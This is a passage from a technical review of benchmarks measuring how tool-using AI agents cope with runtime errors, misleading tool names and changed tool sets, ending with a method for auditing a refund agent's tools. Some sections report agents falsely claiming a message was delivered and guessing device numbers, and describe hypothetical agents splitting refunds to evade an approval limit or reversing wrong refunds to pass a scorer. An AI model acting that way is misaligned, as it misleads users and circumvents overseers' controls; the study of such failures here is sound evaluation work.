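To simulate runtime errors, Zhou and colleagues keep the request and the tools unchanged but replace the result of the agent's first call with one of six fixed error messages. The agent then gets one more turn, and only this turn counts towards the score. It earns full marks for the correct call and none for a wrong call or a text-only reply.

Zhou and colleagues' tables, averaged over the models, don't support their claim that the variation between types of error is small compared with the variation between models.

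| Loss of accuracy, points | Mean of 21 models | o4-mini | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials rejected | 49.0 | 61.3 | 63.8 | 59.3 |
| Rate limit exceeded | 43.4 | 63.8 | 45.7 | 55.3 |
| Reply does not match the tool's schema | 30.5 | 18.6 | 26.6 | 41.7 |
| Server error | 23.3 | 9.5 | 30.2 | 25.6 |
| Time-out | 15.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 28.1 |
| Unreadable reply | 14.3 | 4.0 | 9.0 | 16.1 |
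| All six | 29.3 | 27.6 | 29.3 | 37.7 |

The two errors that lower scores most are also the ones for which an immediate retry is hardest to justify. The message for rejected credentials describes them as "invalid or expired". If a bank's system rejects a customer's access token, sending the same token again is pointless. A good clerk would ask for a new one, but an agent that does this scores zero. The rate-limit message refers to a limit per minute, so the sensible response is to wait, which the test doesn't allow. These two errors account for most of o4-mini's loss, and its average loss over the other four is about 10 points. The headline loss of 30 points therefore includes both agents that give up when they should persist and agents that decline to repeat a call after an error message indicating that it will fail again.

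Zhou and colleagues sorted all 808 failures of one small model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 trained with a method called ToolRL. In 53 percent of them the model made a wrong call, typically to the same tool with a slightly altered argument. In the other 47 percent it gave up and wrote only text. After a balance enquiry timed out, for example, it asked the customer for her token again, although nothing was wrong with the token. The two kinds of failure need different remedies. They also carry different risks in a live shop, because an altered call may refund the wrong amount, whereas giving up leaves the customer's problem unsolved. The split may be quite different in larger models.

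The design is harsh in that every task hits an error on its first call, but lenient in that the error always clears by the second. In a follow-up on the same small model, the time-out came back on retries, up to three times, and the rate of recovery fell from 47.7 to 14.6 percent. The test is also single-turn and always treats a second identical call as correct, so it can't show what happens when the failed call had already taken effect. It therefore misses the most dangerous case in the real shop, a time-out after the money has gone.

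*BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by fixing in advance what kind of recovery each task permits. In the first of its three scenarios, the original tool still works and a retry can succeed. In the second, one tool stays blocked for the whole session and the agent must find another that does the same job. In the third, every route is blocked and the agent should stop and hand the case over. Without this control, an agent that blindly retries looks skilled whenever the fault happens to clear. A sensible response also looks clumsy if the fault happens to persist.

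In addition to the blocked tools, each ordinary call has a 40 percent chance of a random fault, with at most five such faults per session and two in a row for any one tool. Six kinds of fault are explicit, much like those in *AgentRobustBench*. The other three are silent, meaning the call works but the reply is incomplete, out of date or wrong. Across seven models and ten sets of tasks, the score falls in 69 of 70 comparisons, by 1.8 to 46.7 points. The largest drop is from 71.9 to 25.2 percent, for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on one set of retail tasks. GLM-4.7, a much stronger model, drops from 77.5 to 38.5 percent on a multi-turn function-calling benchmark. The only rise is on a set of 50 airline tasks, where Chen and colleagues put the noise at 5 to 7 points, so that rise and several of the small losses may not be real.

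With a 40 percent chance of a fault on each call, a task that needs ten calls has less than a 1 percent chance of running without one. Chen and colleagues describe the setting as a severe stress test, and the size of the losses should be read with that in mind. They also leave the third scenario out of their scoring, because the underlying benchmarks give no credit for stopping correctly. *BENCH2ROBUST* therefore doesn't test whether an agent stops at the right moment, and *AgentRobustBench* counts such a stop as a failure.

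Some of the loss reflects missing information more than missing skill. Chen and colleagues added notes to the agent's prompt that listed which tools can replace which, gave rules for retrying and stopping, and estimated how often each kind of error had been recoverable. On 402 retail tasks with faults, the notes raised the small Qwen3 model's success rate from 20.1 to 36.9 percent with no further training. They barely changed its score on clean tasks. But the estimates come from the same fault generator that the test uses, and the agent updates them from the outcomes of earlier test tasks. Part of the gain therefore comes from knowledge of this simulator, and a real shop would need its own statistics. Reinforcement learning with such faults also helped, but less, and the trained model reached 26.4 percent without the notes.

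### When the agent reports success anyway

A score of zero does not distinguish an agent that admits failure from one that hides it. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) examines this difference using a mock voice-assistant system with 86 working functions in seven domains, 300 conversations and eight kinds of complication, from odd formatting rules to outright failures. When the complication is an outright failure, a language model grades the agent's response from 1 to 5 against a reference answer.

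Seven models averaged 3.72 when the system had broken down and the right response was to tell the user so. They averaged 2.77 when the error message contained a hint for working around the problem, such as a note that searches were temporarily limited to recent items. Two reasoning models, Qwen3-235B-Thinking and Claude 4 Sonnet in thinking mode, did somewhat better than the rest.

The study's examples are more worrying than its averages. In one, the user wants to text the last person who messaged her. The message history returns an error and a hint that only recent messages are available. Instead of asking for fewer messages, the agent picks the first name in her contacts, sends that person a greeting and reports that it delivered the message. In another, the user asks for a film on the bedroom television, but the device list is unavailable. The agent guesses device numbers one by one, which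 in a live system might start the film on somebody else's screen. These examples show that agents can fail this way, but the study doesn't report how often they do. In production, such failures would matter far more than their share of failed tasks suggests, because the user wouldn't know that anything had gone wrong and a simple log of completed calls wouldn't show it.

### Misleading names and cluttered replies

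The 40-point loss in *AgentRobustBench* comes from six types of perturbation that Zhou and colleagues call "reward" perturbations. These change the tool names and descriptions that the agent reads, and add an extra tool. The name is misleading in the terms used here, because the price of a call doesn't affect the agent's score.

In four of the six types, the test adds a near-copy of the right tool. It also adds a phrase such as "Please use a cost-effective option" to the request, and lists costs or response times in the descriptions that point to the original tool. In two of these four types, the copy has a tempting suffix that contradicts its description, such as `_Budget` or `_Fast`, and in the other two the suffix is neutral. The small ToolRL model loses 44 points when the copy with the higher listed cost has a tempting name, and 25 when the name is neutral. Many models apparently choose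 by name rather than by description. o4-mini loses only 10 to 16 points on these four types.

In the remaining two types, the added tool has an abbreviated name and becomes the correct answer. A published example has the request "What is the capital of Brazil?" and a tool called `country_info.capital`. The altered version adds `cou_info.cap` and counts only that tool as correct, although the request is unchanged and doesn't ask for a cheap or fast tool. Every model, from the smallest to o4-mini, scores only 4 to 22 percent. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as another case of bias towards familiar names, since only the description identifies the preferred tool. It is at least as plausible that the models chose a reasonable tool and were marked wrong because the answer key had changed. The two abbreviated types each lower o4-mini's accuracy by about 60 points and account for most of its average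 loss of 33 points. The other four types are more useful to a developer who wants to know whether tool metadata will confuse an agent.

Irrelevant content in an otherwise successful reply is a more ordinary problem. A shop's product search may return sponsored items among the real matches, and a share-price tool may include a company that paid to appear. In its isolated tests, *Beyond Perfect APIs* gives the model a correct conversation so far with a single complication, so errors can't build up. Sponsored and other irrelevant results lower the average accuracy of ten models from 59.8 to 47.0 percent. Peculiar formatting rules, such as a tracking number that needs the carrier's name in front, lower it from 66.3 to 58.5 percent. Functions with confusingly similar names lower it by 4.6 points, and promotional notices by 1.9.

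The paper reports the first of these losses as 27.3 percent. The 12.8-point drop is about 27 percent of the lower score, but 21 percent of the original score. For complications that pile up over a conversation, the paper reports an average decline of 34.3 percent and a maximum of 63.2 percent, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures may also be shares of the lower score, in which case the average loss is about 26 percent of the original score.

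Noise in a tool reply can cause a failure later in the session, even if the agent handles it correctly at first. In one failure of this kind, a user asks for quick recipes and the search returns real matches mixed with sponsored ones. The agent filters out the sponsored recipes and shows her a list of eight. When she asks for the fifth and seventh, it loses track of its filtering and fetches two sponsored recipes instead of the two she saw. Wang and colleagues find something consistent with this when they vary the timing of noise. For most models, noise does more harm in the middle of a session than at the start or the end. They suggest that by the middle, the agent has begun to commit to what it has read.

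False data can make a task impossible. If a tool returns a wrong order total and no other tool could reveal the mistake, even a perfect agent would fail, and the lost points would not measure robustness. Wang and colleagues therefore constrain their noise to keep tasks solvable. Their results for false and misleading replies are reliable only to the extent that this constraint holds, which is harder to verify for a plausible wrong number than for an error message.

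### Larger, newer and reasoning models

In *AgentRobustBench*, these weaknesses don't reliably shrink as models grow from 8B to 32B parameters. Runtime errors lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 29.3 points, Qwen3-14B's by 25.0 and Qwen3-32B's by 37.7. Qwen3-32B had a higher clean score than Qwen3-8B, but with errors both scored about 38 percent. The published uncertainties are wide enough that the 8-point difference between their losses could be chance, so the results don't show that larger models are more fragile.

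*BENCH2ROBUST* covers a wider range of sizes, and its results are more mixed. On the retail tasks of τ²-bench, the loss shrinks from 40 points for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 24, 22 and 16 for the versions with 8, 32 and 235 billion. On the function-calling benchmark, the largest model loses the most, 33.5 points, but it also had by far the highest clean score. All four models keep between 43 and 56 percent of their clean scores on that benchmark, so whether scale appears to help depends partly on whether the loss is measured in points or as a proportion of the clean score. The 4-billion model is also a different variant from the others, a reasoning model, so size isn't the only difference being compared.

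Wang and colleagues argue that reasoning ability does not make models robust, and that reasoning models tend to invent elaborate justifications for noise instead of discarding it. Their scores only partly support this. On τ²-bench, tool noise cuts the average score by 31 percent for reasoning configurations and 38 percent for the others. Reasoning configurations have a similar advantage on VitaBench, and lose more than the others only on the search tasks. The scores do show that clean performance is a poor guide to performance with noise. Qwen3-Max in thinking mode has the best clean score on τ²-bench, at 87 percent, but falls behind GPT-5.2, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet under tool noise.

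None of the four studies covers a frontier model from the second half of 2026. The most recent OpenAI and Anthropic models in any of them are GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, both in *AgentNoiseBench*, and *BENCH2ROBUST* has no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Current systems may well show smaller drops than those reported here. The difference between o4-mini and the small open models on time-outs and unreadable replies suggests this, at least for faults where the agent should clearly keep trying.

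### How often such faults occur

To turn a measured drop into an expected loss in production, one needs the frequency of each fault. If fault $k$ affects a fraction $p_k$ of tasks and lowers success by $d_k$ when it occurs, and faults rarely coincide, the total loss is roughly

$$\sum_k p_k\, d_k$$

Perturbation tests estimate the $d_k$. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in five contains a typo and one task in a thousand runs into expired credentials. With the average losses from *AgentRobustBench*, typos would lower overall success by about 1.5 points and expired credentials by 0.05. Expired credentials would then matter thirty times less than typos in the shop, even though they look six times worse in the benchmark. Other frequencies could reverse the order.

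All four teams made some effort to choose realistic faults. Zhou and colleagues link each type to a public fault report or a published study, which shows that something similar has happened but not how often. Wang and colleagues chose their categories by how often problems occur in real logs, but after later tuning the strength of the noise no longer matches those logs. In *Beyond Perfect APIs*, a language model rated how likely each complication was for each function and then wrote the scenario, so the realism depends on that model's judgement. *BENCH2ROBUST* sets its rates by hand. Even the drops $d_k$ may not carry over to a live shop, which has people who notice trouble, software that retries calls before the agent sees an error, and tasks of a different length.

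### Whether clean training is to blame

A drop in performance under perturbation shows that an agent is fragile, but not why. Wang and colleagues attribute the fragility to training data from which developers have removed the noise. This explanation is plausible and matches the mechanism the theory suggested, but they did not test it. If a model handles expired credentials badly, they may have been absent from its training, it may have learned the wrong response to them, or the problem may be hard. These causes are hard to tell apart because most of the models in these studies come from laboratories that disclose little about their training environments.

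In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou and colleagues tested three small models before and after ToolRL, which trains a model with GRPO on 4,000 undamaged examples of tool calls. Training raised accuracy on clean tasks by 3, 11 and 13 points, but lowered accuracy after runtime errors by 1 to 5 points in all three models. A version trained to imitate such clean examples, without reinforcement learning, lost far more. It scored 60 percent on clean tasks but only about 2 percent after an error, compared with 37 percent after an error for the model it started from.

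This result would be expected if clean training eroded recovery habits learned in pretraining. But five other models in the study, trained from Qwen3 with two different reinforcement-learning methods, don't follow the pattern. Compared with the Qwen3 model of the same size, three score 4 to 9 points higher after runtime errors, one scores about the same and one scores 7 points lower. One of the two methods trains the agent in long sessions with simulated users, whereas ToolRL rewards the correctness of individual calls, so the training format may matter as much as whether the training is clean. The training setups also differ in their data and scoring, and comparing finished models can't separate these influences. Isolating the effect of clean training would require two training runs that are identical except for the faults.

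## Tests that change the available actions, and how to audit an action set

Most of the faults in the previous tests leave the agent with the tools it expects, but the refund agent's tools also change when it moves to the real shop. `refund_order` no longer exists, `refund_item` does a similar job, and the agent has never used `request_approval` or `transfer_to_human`. The theory above divides such changes into removed, added and altered actions. These categories are too coarse to predict errors. For example, renaming a parameter and switching from dollars to cents both count as alterations, but using the old name makes the call fail at once, while using the old unit sends the wrong amount of money.

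### Six kinds of difference

The table gives a finer classification, with an invented example of each kind from the refund agent's move.

| Difference | Example | Error to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Tool exists only in training | `refund_order` | The agent calls a tool that does not exist, or gives up |
| Tool exists only in production | `transfer_to_human` | The agent ignores the tool and tries to settle every complaint itself |
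| New name or parameters | `get_order` expects `order_number` instead of `order_id` | The agent sends the old parameter and the shop rejects the call |
| Same name, different effect | The refund amount is in cents instead of dollars | The call succeeds and the customer receives 40 cents |
| Same effect, but with a limit on permission, rate or speed | Refunds above 100 dollars need approval | The agent repeats the refused call or looks for a way round the limit |
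| Reversible only in training | The mock shop can cancel a refund | The agent issues a refund to test a guess |

Rejected calls appear in the logs, and the harness can return the error to the agent. A change in what a call does is harder to notice because every call succeeds. An agent that reads tool descriptions carefully can adapt to a documented switch from dollars to cents, but careful reading doesn't help if the description still lists the unit as dollars.

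Limits can lead to worse behaviour than a repeated call. Suppose a customer is owed 150 dollars and the shop refuses the refund because it exceeds the limit. The agent could send two refunds of 75 dollars instead. A scorer that checks only the total would count this as a success, although the agent has evaded the approval rule. A mock shop without limits gives the agent no reason to learn that this is wrong. Delays can cause duplicate refunds. If a refund takes an hour to appear in the order record, an agent that checks immediately may conclude that it failed and send it again.

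Whether actions can be reversed affects how cautious the agent learns to be. In training, the harness restores the database after every rollout, so a refund to the wrong person scores 0, the same as an unanswered ticket, and the agent has no added incentive to avoid the wrong refund. Some mock shops also let the agent undo its own actions during a rollout. If the scorer compares only the final database, as in τ-bench, an agent that refunds the wrong order and then reverses the refund gets full marks, even though in the real shop the money may already have gone.

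The public fault reports that Zhou and colleagues collected include several of these errors. Users of two agent frameworks reported calls to tools that were not on the agent's list. In a tool server for the network-inventory program NetBox, a search filter had a misleading description, so searches returned every record instead of the requested ones, with no error message. τ-bench also had a tool that found one-stop flights but was described as finding direct flights.

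### Adding tools to the list

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, tested what happens when an agent has more tools to choose from. They took 200 single-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool calls, and used language models to generate roughly three related tools for each. For example, the longer list for a question about the most points scored in one basketball game could include a tool for career totals. They filtered out new tools that were too similar to the original. The average number of tools per task rose from 2.7 to 5.6.

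The longer lists lowered the accuracy of all nine models by 1 to 8 percent of their original scores. The loss ranged from 2 tasks out of 200 for Qwen2.5-72B to 15 for IBM's Granite3.1-8B. Depending on the model, the agent chose the wrong tool in 23 to 56 percent of the new failures. In another 23 to 71 percent, it chose the right tool but filled in its parameters incorrectly, so the extra tools also affected how agents used the correct one.

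Some of these failures are debatable. When a user asked for Manchester United's ranking in the Premier League, one agent fetched the whole league table instead of calling the tool that returns a single team's position. The scorer counted this as wrong, although the table contains the answer.

In this study, rephrasing requests while keeping the original tools degraded performance by 8 to 19 percent across all nine models. Zhou and colleagues summarize the study as finding 13 to 19 percent degradation, which is the rephrasing result for five locally run models. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor attribute most of the degradation to the scoring, since 70 to 90 percent of the errors were mismatched parameter values. After one rephrasing, agents entered "Miami, FL" as the location, but the answer key accepted only "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL".

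*AgentRobustBench* has harsher tests. In five of its six action perturbations, Zhou and colleagues add a second tool with the same name as the correct one. In the sixth, they add related tools with different names, much as Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor did.

| Loss of accuracy, points (negative = gain) | Mean of 21 models | o4-mini | Qwen3-32B | MUA-RL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same name, no description or parameters | 18.6 | 19.0 | 16.0 | 2.9 |
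| Same name, correct description, no parameters | 17.0 | 14.9 | 10.8 | −5.7 |
| Same name, no description, wrong parameters | 15.1 | 16.1 | 11.1 | −5.5 |
| Same name, correct description, wrong parameters | 18.1 | 15.7 | 9.8 | −3.7 |
| Same name, swapped description, wrong parameters | 16.0 | 18.5 | 11.1 | −4.7 |
| Related tools with different names | 8.5 | 12.1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Averaged over the six types, 19 of the 21 models lose between 10 and 20 points, mostly because of the same-name tools. An agent that confuses two tools with the same name still calls the right name, so the loss must come from other errors. The agent may follow the duplicate's definition and send wrong or missing arguments, choose a third tool, or make no call.

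The exception is MUA-RL-32B, a Qwen3 model trained in long sessions with simulated users, which scores higher with four of the five kinds of duplicate than without them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the duplicates help it tell tools apart. The choice of tasks could also explain the gain. The same-name tests leave out at least the 51 tasks from one of the five source benchmarks, but the losses are measured against clean accuracy on all 199 tasks. If the remaining tasks are easier, MUA-RL-32B's gain could be an artefact, and the other models' true losses would be larger than reported. If they are harder, part of every loss comes from the change of tasks. On the test with related tools, which covers all 199 tasks, MUA-RL-32B loses 6 points, the same as Qwen3-32B.

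Tools with duplicate names occur in practice, but the agent may never get to choose between them. In the fault report behind these tests, two tool servers registered the same name and OpenAI's software kit for building agents stopped responding. A developer can prevent this by having the harness reject duplicate names. Related tools with different names are harder to avoid because a real shop needs many of them. So the smaller losses, 8.5 points on average in *AgentRobustBench* and 1 to 8 percent in the BFCL tests, probably better reflect what a well-run system would face.

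### Renaming and redefining tools

*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) changes how tools are presented but not what they do. The researchers rename or reorder parameters, add outdated examples to descriptions and add distracting tools with overlapping descriptions. They test their main model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 300 tasks from DICE-BENCH, in which the details of a request are spread over a conversation between several people, and on 200 BFCL tasks with stronger changes.

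After the changes, the model failed 85 of the DICE-BENCH tasks, but it had solved only 22 of these before. It failed 84 of the BFCL tasks, 45 of which it had previously solved. The changes broke about 7 percent of the DICE-BENCH tasks and 22 percent of the BFCL tasks. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues applied each change separately to the DICE-BENCH tasks, distracting tools caused most of the harm, and edits to descriptions and parameter names caused less. The original tasks offer the agent a single tool, so adding even one distracting tool means it has to choose. The effect may be smaller for an agent that already chooses among twenty tools.

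In 20 of the 22 new failures on DICE-BENCH and all 45 on BFCL, the call was invalid or incomplete, so software could detect the problem before executing it. This result depends on the study's design, which never changed the tools' effects and so could not produce errors like the refund of 40 cents.

Production systems can often repair detectable errors without further training. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' repair software, SchemaShield-Lite, checks each call for a valid tool name, the required fields and the right structure. If a check fails, the software sends the model the errors, the invalid call and a short description of the tool, and requests a corrected call. If the tool name is missing, the model first chooses again from the visible list of tools.

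This raised accuracy from 71.7 to 81.3 percent on DICE-BENCH and from 58.0 to 80.5 percent on BFCL. It recovered 19 of the 22 newly broken tasks on DICE-BENCH and 33 of the 45 on BFCL, without breaking any that the model had solved. In separate runs, repeating the same prompt gained at most 2 points, so the information about the error matters more than the second attempt. Part of the gain came from fixing calls that were wrong before any change. The repairs used 33 to 47 percent more tokens, and in one run added about 3.5 seconds per task on average.

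Chattopadhyay and colleagues checked whether their changes were realistic by comparing them with 11 entries in the official change logs of the note-taking software company Notion and the payment company Stripe. Six entries matched their changes to documentation and parameters. Three resembled the addition of neighbouring tools, and two were larger restructurings that the study does not cover. Eleven hand-picked entries can't show how often each kind of change occurs, but they show that ordinary software companies make such changes.

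These studies test finished models whose training tools are mostly unknown. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) also controlled the training. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in a small simulated environment, on questions about places and simple calculations. One version learned by imitating example solutions and the other by GRPO. Once both had learned to perform well with the original tools, the researchers introduced changes that had never appeared in training.

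Several of the changes test whether an agent reads a tool's description or relies on its name. One test replaces each meaningful name with a random identifier such as `Tool_2A3D`, so only the description shows what the tool does. Another keeps the name but changes the description to forbid the tool's use, so an agent that still calls it must be ignoring the description. A third changes a tool's calculation, such as multiplying by 0.1 instead of 0.5, and documents the change. Other tests replace a chain of tools with a single one, or require the output of tool B before the agent can call tool A, although it learned the opposite order.

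Both agents did worse after the changes. Lv and colleagues conclude that the imitating agent relied heavily on memorized names and sequences. The agent trained by reinforcement learning relied more on what the descriptions meant, but it was poor at recognizing when the available tools could not solve a task. They attribute this to a reward that favours reaching an answer. Such an agent might try another tool instead of handing the case over if a shop removed `refund_order` and offered no substitute. The experiment covers one small model and one simple environment, so it is better evidence for the direction of these differences than for their size in a commercial agent.

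### Training in the deployed harness

A developer can avoid many of these problems by training the agent with the tools it will have after release. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this approach in detail. Composer 2 is a model that Cursor trained for the agent built into its code editor. The agent can read and edit files, run commands, and search code and the web.

Some of these tools depend on Cursor's servers, so Cursor trains the agent against a shadow deployment, a separate copy of its production back end. The agent calls the same implementation that users have without affecting them. Its code runs on the same computing platform as Cursor's cloud agents. To evaluate the model during training, Cursor uses a fixed version of the production back end and editor. Training with a copy of the production back end means that developers don't have to maintain a separate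 imitation of each tool, and that quirks in the real tools also appear in training.

Cursor still deliberately makes training differ from deployment in some ways. Training sometimes applies stricter checks to tool arguments, so that the agent learns to write precise calls, and sometimes leaves out certain tools to make the model easier to steer. The stricter checks are fairly safe because a precise call also works in a more tolerant system. Training with looser checks would be risky, because an agent that learned in a tolerant mock shop might have many of its calls rejected in a strict one. Leaving a tool out of training also means the agent gets no practice with it.

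An agent may have the right tools in training but not practise with all of them. Cursor noticed during training that its model would start to use only the terminal, which can do much of what the specialized tools do. The company monitors for this and occasionally adds rewards to correct it. An audit that compares only lists of tools would miss the problem.

Cursor's results also give a rough idea of how much a model's score depends on the harness. The table shows every case where Cursor reports both a score from its own harness and the one published by the model's developer. SWE-bench Multilingual consists of software issues in several programming languages, and Terminal-Bench of command-line tasks.

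| Model and benchmark | Cursor's harness | Developer's figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, SWE-bench Multilingual | 75.8 | 77.8 | −2.0 |
| Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.8 | 76.2 | −2.4 |
| GLM-5, SWE-bench Multilingual | 66.9 | 73.3 | −6.4 |
| Kimi K2.5, SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | −7.9 |
| GPT-5.4, Terminal-Bench | 66.5 | 75.1 | −8.6 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, Terminal-Bench | 64.8 | 77.3 | −12.5 |
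| GPT-5.2, Terminal-Bench | 60.5 | 62.2 | −1.7 |
| GLM-5, Terminal-Bench | 59.6 | 56.2 | +3.4 |
| Kimi K2.5, Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | −3.5 |

Eight of the nine scores are lower in Cursor's harness, but part of the difference surely has other causes. Developers tend to publish results from settings that suit their models. Cursor used its own prompts, and those for SWE-bench contained no advice about writing or running tests. OpenAI's safety filters also blocked five Terminal-Bench tasks for GPT-5.4 and three for GPT-5.3 Codex, and Cursor scored these as failures. The comparison is consistent with an unfamiliar harness lowering scores by several points, but it can't separate that effect from the others.

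Kimi K2.5 is the most informative case because Cursor built Composer 2 from it. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scores 73.7 in Cursor's harness, 8.6 points more than Kimi K2.5 in the same harness. But Kimi's developer reports almost the same score for Kimi K2.5 as Composer 2's, so much of the gain from Cursor's training on this benchmark could be adaptation to the harness. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 scores 61.7, well above both figures for Kimi K2.5, so adaptation alone is a less likely explanation there. Cursor's training also included further pretraining on code. Measuring how much it helps to train and test in the same harness would require a second model trained the same way in a different harness.

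### Varying the tools during training

The opposing view is that an agent trained with a single set of tools may memorize them. Ghosh and colleagues' theory implies that an agent has no reason to check the unit in a mock shop that always uses dollars. If half the training shops use cents and their descriptions give the unit, an agent that always enters dollars fails in those shops, so it has a reason to read the description.

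The problem is older than language-model agents. A traditional reinforcement-learning policy for a fixed list of actions has one output for each, so it has no way to choose an action that someone adds later. A policy can handle new actions only if it receives some representation $z_a$ of each action $a$ as an input. It can then score every action on the current list $A$ and choose with probability

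$$\pi(a \mid h, A) = \frac{\exp f(h, z_a)}{\sum_{b \in A} \exp f(h, z_b)}$$

where $h$ is the history so far and $f$ is a learned score for how well an action fits the situation. A language-model agent works in roughly this way, with the tool's name, description and parameters as the representation. The formula allows for new tools, but it doesn't ensure that $f$ scores them sensibly. If the names never change in training, $f$ can depend on the name alone and ignore the description. Lv and colleagues' tests with random identifiers and forbidden tools look for exactly this fault.

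There is little evidence that varying the training tasks fixes the fault. Zhou and colleagues retrained a model with 3 billion parameters on altered tasks, which included all six of their action perturbations. It lost an average of 14.7 points under these perturbations, compared with 14.3 for the version trained on clean tasks. They suggest that the model is too small to learn the distinction. But most of the perturbations consist of duplicate names, and an agent that learns to handle duplicates may learn nothing about units or renamed parameters. The result is discouraging for one kind of variation in one small model, but other kinds may still help.

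Whether a developer should train with fixed or varied tools depends largely on who controls the production tools. Cursor controls its own editor, so training in the deployed harness directly improves the product it sells. A company that sells a general model to thousands of customers cannot copy all their tools and has more reason to vary tool names, parameters and harnesses. Even a developer with a single product should vary the details that are likely to change after release. To test the two approaches, a developer could train two copies of a model for the same number of steps, one with fixed tools and one with varied tools, and compare them in both the deployed harness and an unfamiliar one. Varied training might reduce performance in the deployed harness, and the comparison would show whether the gain elsewhere justifies the loss.

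### Auditing the refund agent's tools

An action-set audit is a systematic search for the differences described above. The steps below combine two practices from software engineering. The first is comparing interface descriptions automatically. Chattopadhyay and colleagues mention a program, AutoGuard, that compares two versions of an interface and flags changes in its methods, parameters, responses and schemas. The second is contract testing, in which developers check that a service responds to specified calls as agreed.

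1. Export the list of tools from training and from production exactly as the model receives them. The harness may rename or hide tools, so the source code is not a reliable substitute. In Cursor's training, the tools depend on the environment, and many production systems first select the tools most relevant to a request. In either case the audit needs a sample of lists.

2. Match tools by what they do. `refund_order` and `refund_item` belong together despite their different names, and one tool in training may correspond to several in production. Any tool without a partner exists in only one of the two settings.

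3. Compare the schemas of each pair, including parameter names, required fields, types, units, default values and the format of replies.

4. Send the same calls to both back ends and compare the replies and the resulting records. The calls should include invalid arguments, empty results and the same request sent twice. In production, calls that change something need test accounts and test orders. This is the only step that can reveal an undocumented difference, such as a refund tool whose description says dollars but which takes cents.

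5. Compare permissions, rate limits, delays and side effects. For each tool that changes a record, find out whether anyone can reverse the change, for how long, and whether the agent itself can do so.

6. Estimate how much each difference matters from the number of production tasks it affects.

7. Fix the difference, mask the tool or randomize the detail, then run the affected tasks again.

For the sixth step, let $n_k$ be the number of tasks that difference $k$ affects, $q_k$ the fraction of those that the agent mishandles because of it, and $c_k$ the cost of one such failure. The expected cost is $n_k q_k c_k$. $n_k$ comes from production logs, and $q_k$ comes from a trial on a sample of affected tasks, using a test copy of the production tools. The table gives invented figures for an audit of the refund agent.

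| Difference | Tickets affected per 1,000 | Share mishandled | Failures per 1,000 | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund tool takes cents but its description says dollars | 800 | 100% | 800 | Correct the description in production |
| `refund_item` replaces `refund_order` | 800 | 10% | 80 | Put `refund_item` in the mock shop and remove `refund_order` |
| Refunds above 100 dollars need approval | 120 | 40% | 48 | Add the limit and `request_approval` to the mock shop |
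| `transfer_to_human` exists only in production | 50 | 90% | 45 | Add the tool, and tasks that require it |
| Parameter names for `get_order` differ between client shops | 1,000 | 3% | 30 | Vary the names between training tasks |
| Closing a ticket is final in production | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | Make closure final in the mock shop and penalize early closure |

The number of calls alone would be a poor guide to priority, because the two differences that affect every ticket cause the fewest failures. Weighting failures by severity can change the order again. If the shop considers an unapproved refund twenty times as serious as a refund of the wrong amount, and all 48 failures in the third row are unapproved refunds, their weighted total is 960, more than the 800 for the wrong unit. Some differences deserve attention however rarely they occur, especially those that let the agent do something irreversible.

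Call frequencies can also mislead when a tool exists only in production. If the agent never calls `transfer_to_human`, the tool looks unimportant in its logs. The tickets that human clerks passed to a manager before the agent was deployed give a better estimate of how often the tool is needed.

Fixing a difference is usually the best remedy when production has a single known behaviour. A wrong description needs fixing in production, because copying the error into the mock shop would teach the agent to distrust a description that someone may later correct. Randomizing is appropriate when production varies, for example when client shops use different parameter names. The training descriptions must then state each variant correctly, or the agent can learn the variants only by trial and error.

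*Action masking*, another technique from reinforcement learning, prevents an agent from choosing actions that are unavailable. Let $m(a, h)$ be 1 if action $a$ is allowed after history $h$ and 0 if it is not. The masked policy is

$$\pi_m(a \mid h) = \frac{m(a, h)\,\pi(a \mid h)}{\sum_b m(b, h)\,\pi(b \mid h)}$$

Suppose the agent would choose `refund_order` with probability 0.7, `refund_item` with 0.2 and `transfer_to_human` with 0.1. If the mask excludes `refund_order`, the other two probabilities become about 0.67 and 0.33. The mask guarantees that the agent doesn't call the missing tool, but it doesn't guarantee that either alternative is right for this customer. The agent almost always used `refund_order` in training, so its preferences between the other two may be poor. Applying the same mask during training is safer because the agent can then learn what to do without the tool.

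For a language-model agent, removing a tool from the prompt is only a partial mask, because the model can still generate the tool's name. The harness can enforce the mask by blocking that name during generation, or by rejecting the finished call and returning an error. A mask can also depend on the situation. For example, the harness could block `refund_item` for amounts above 100 dollars until a manager has approved the refund. To prevent the agent from splitting a refund to stay under the limit, the harness would have to apply the limit to the total refunded on each order.

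## The same tasks in simulated and real settings

The tests described so far contain only the faults and tool changes that researchers thought of, at frequencies they chose. Running the same agent on the same tasks in simulation and in a real setting avoids both limits, because real customers, websites and apps produce faults that no researcher selected, at the rates at which they naturally occur. The difference between the two scores is the sim-to-real gap, including any change in behaviour caused by the agent noticing that one setting is artificial.

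In practice, the two settings seldom share their tasks or their scorer. Let $\psi_s(T, J)$ be the agent's score in simulation on task set $T$ with scorer $J$, and $\psi_r(T, J)$ its score in the real setting. If a researcher compares a simulated benchmark, with tasks $T_s$ and scorer $J_s$, with a real one that uses $T_r$ and $J_r$, the difference splits into three parts:

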